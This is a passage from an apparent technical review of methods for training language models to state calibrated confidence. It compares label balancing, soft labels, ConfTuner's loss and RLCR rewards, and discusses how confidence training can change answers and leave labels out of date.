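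Balancing also makes the average label 0.5, whatever the model's real accuracy. On GSM8K, the model answered 95% of questions correctly, but its ECE rose from 0.034 before this training to 0.306 after it. With so few errors, overconfidence could account for at most 0.054 of the 0.306, so the model had become badly underconfident on easy questions. The balanced labels are a plausible cause, though the paper doesn't report the unbalanced run's results for each benchmark. Reinforcement learning with RLCR afterwards reduced ECE to 0.028.

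### Wrong answers in the training text

Low confidence labels mostly belong to wrong answers, so a training set with enough low-confidence examples will usually contain many wrong answers, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write those answers. Hager and colleagues varied how many wrong answers per question could enter the training set, using Instruct-T5, a small model that had not seen the questions before.

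| Wrong answers allowed per question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 52.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% | 44.7% |

Eight points of accuracy is a lot to lose for a gain of 0.034 in AUROC. If a question has one right example and two wrong ones, a model that imitated them perfectly would be wrong two times in three. Part of the AUROC gain may not reflect better judgement, since the added mistakes could be easy to recognise. FLAN-T5's accuracy, by contrast, stayed between 61% and 62% throughout.

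Cacioli's two runs suggest that wrong answers in the training text aren't always the cause of lost accuracy. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7% when the text included 893 wrong answers. It fell to 49.6% in the filtered run, which had none, so something else about the fine-tuning must have caused most of the drop.

Wang and colleagues' solution is to train the confidence on every response but the reasoning and the answer only on correct ones. The model sees its own mistake, learns to write a low number after it, and gets no encouragement to repeat it. They compared this with simpler schemes on the eight mathematics benchmarks:

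| What the loss covers | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 |
| Confidence only, all responses | 43.6% | 0.746 | 0.174 |
| Everything, all responses | 58.5% | 0.617 | 0.277 |
| The same, with confidence given half the weight | 58.5% | 0.767 | 0.169 |
| Everything, correct responses only, half weight | 59.9% | 0.776 | 0.170 |
| Confidence on all, reasoning on correct ones, half weight | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 |

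Among the schemes that train the reasoning, the largest improvement comes from the weighting. A written solution can run to thousands of tokens and the confidence to only a few, so the confidence barely affects an ordinary average over tokens. Leaving out wrong reasoning further improved calibration and ranking but didn't help accuracy, which was 58.5% either way.

The training set in the row for correct responses only left out wrong answers, as Cacioli's unsuccessful one did. But Wang and colleagues' labels still ran from 0.51 to 1 in equal numbers, and the model learned to rank its answers. So variety in the labels seems to be essential. Wrong answers are one way to get it, and in Wang and colleagues' scheme they are the only source of the lowest labels.

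### One label, a spread of labels or a reward

Fine-tuning on "70%" treats "71%" as no better than "5%". A soft label would give nearby answers partial credit, for example by putting half the weight on 70% and a quarter each on 60% and 80%. Results from ordinary classifiers give some support for soft labels. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), models trained on the full spread of human annotators' labels matched that spread better than models trained on the majority label. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on a set of ambiguous sentence pairs and stayed about the same on a set of hard images.

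A single label drawn at random from the spread would teach the same thing on average. If $q_i$ is the weight on value $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the model's probability of writing it, the expected loss from random draws equals the loss from the soft label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}\left[-\log \pi_i\right] = -\sum_i q_i\log\pi_i$$

The two kinds of label differ in how noisy they are. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a related task, training 12 models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution. The results were statistically indistinguishable with the same number of updates, although the main runs with single draws used about ten times as many updates.

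For stated confidence, though, both versions use the wrong objective. The loss is lowest when $\pi$ equals $q$, so the model learns to write 60% on some occasions and 80% on others. This works badly with right-or-wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate labels of 0 and 1, its Brier score was 0.325, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.332. Using group accuracy as the label gave 0.199, and the half-and-half mixture gave 0.177.

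Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, keep the right-or-wrong label $y$ but replace the loss. The model gives probability $\pi_i$ to each confidence value $c_i$ from 0% to 100%, and the loss is the average squared error over those values:

$$\ell = \sum_i \pi_i\,(y-c_i)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model puts all its probability on writing "70%", its expected loss is 0.21. If it writes "100%" with probability 0.7 and "0%" with probability 0.3, as imitation would teach it to do, its expected loss is 0.42. The loss is lowest when the model always writes the value nearest its true chance of being right. The method needs no sample groups. Training on HotpotQA reduced average ECE across that and four other datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

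Rewards have a weakness that imitation lacks, and Wang and colleagues derive it. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating value $i$, and $J$ the model's average reward. The push on the score $z_i$ that the model gives to that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A value the model rarely writes therefore gets little push, however good it is. Suppose a model writes "100%" with probability 0.99 and "70%" with probability 0.01, when 70% is correct. The push towards "70%" is about 0.0009 under the Brier reward and 0.99 under imitation of the label "70%", roughly a thousand times larger. ConfTuner's loss has the same form as the reward, so it shares the problem. Qwen may have improved so little partly because its probability was concentrated on few values at the start.

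The three untrained models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Using imitation first, to spread the values out, and the reward second should therefore work better than either alone:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Other reasoning: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Imitation | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
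| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Imitation, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Starting from imitation improved ECE and AUROC compared with the reward alone, both for RLCR and for the four other reward methods that Wang and colleagues tried. For three of those four, however, ECE on mathematics was no better than after imitation alone. They repeated two methods over three random seeds, and the advantage over the reward alone held for both. The combination gets more training than either part, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Imitation alone made the ranking worse outside mathematics, which is a reason to follow it with the reward. Damani and colleagues had found that a short round of fine-tuning before RLCR lowered accuracy on other subjects by seven points. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy outside mathematics was slightly higher with imitation first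 (45.7%) than without it (44.0%).

### Confidence labels can change the answers

It would be natural to assume that a loss on the confidence tokens alone leaves the answers as they were. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found otherwise. They trained small models on GSM8K questions, labelling each with the share of ten samples that matched the correct answer. The loss covered only the confidence, which came after the reasoning and the answer. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2:

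| | Accuracy: before | after | Average tokens: before | after | AUROC: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.7% | 71.3% | 227 | 289 | 0.506 | 0.813 |
| MATH-500 | 41.2% | 56.6% | 417 | 559 | 0.496 | 0.630 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 65.4% | 69.5% | 211 | 293 | 0.539 | 0.726 |

After training, the model began to check its work, with phrases such as "let me double-check". GPT-4.1 found checking in 20% of the trained model's GSM8K responses, up from under 1.5% before training, though no training example had rewarded it. The longest responses had the lowest confidence, but hard questions take longer anyway, so the rise in average length is better evidence of a change. The accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose by 1.4 to 4.8 points.

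A control model trained on random labels suggests that the content of the labels mattered. On GSM8K, its accuracy (about 69.2%) and average response length (239 tokens) were close to the untrained model's. Its ECE was about 0.11, roughly half the untrained model's 0.21, but random labels can lower calibration error just by making an overconfident model state lower confidence.

It isn't clear why this should produce checking. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the confidence, so an update meant for one can alter the other, for better or worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of loss cut accuracy on mathematics from 59.3% to 43.6%. The two studies differ in model, data and training settings, and we can't tell from them which of these determines whether the effect is good or bad. GUPO also restricts its loss to the statement of uncertainty, but these results show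 that the restriction alone doesn't keep the answers fixed.

### When the labels go out of date

Changes like these make labels computed from earlier samples outdated. If training raises accuracy on MATH-500 by 15 points, a 40% label computed before training for one of its questions is probably too low. If training lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, as in Cacioli's run, the labels are on average too high. Fitting the map more carefully can't prevent this error, because it arises after the map is fitted.

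Some designs limit the drift. Jenane and colleagues switch on their trained adapter only after the original model has answered. Jang and colleagues offer an optional penalty for moving the probabilities of the reasoning and answer away from the original model's. Without the penalty, accuracy dropped sharply when the model stated its confidence before reasoning. Cacioli proposes training the model to reproduce its original greedy answer word for word and add only the confidence. A reward for correctness mostly avoids the problem, because it is based on responses that the current model has just written.

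Measuring the drift requires sampling a new group of answers from the trained model for each of a few hundred held-out questions, with the same prompt and temperature as before. The comparison needs a baseline because two groups from an unchanged model also differ. For an answer with a true frequency of 0.6, the frequencies in two groups of ten differ by about 0.17 on average. A shift of 0.05 is too small to detect on one question. Over 500 questions, the average signed difference has a standard error of only about 0.01, so a general rise or fall of 0.05 would be detectable. Rises on some questions can cancel falls on others, so the average absolute difference should also be compared with the baseline.

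If the frequencies haven't changed but the accuracy at each frequency has, refitting the map on new labelled answers is enough. If the frequencies have changed by more than the calibration error a developer will accept, the developer needs to replace the old labels using new samples. None of these studies tests a schedule for this, but any later stage that trains the answers, such as reinforcement learning for accuracy, is an obvious time to check. Checking with ten samples for each of 500 questions takes 5,000 answers, whereas Hager and colleagues drew two million for each dataset to make the labels.
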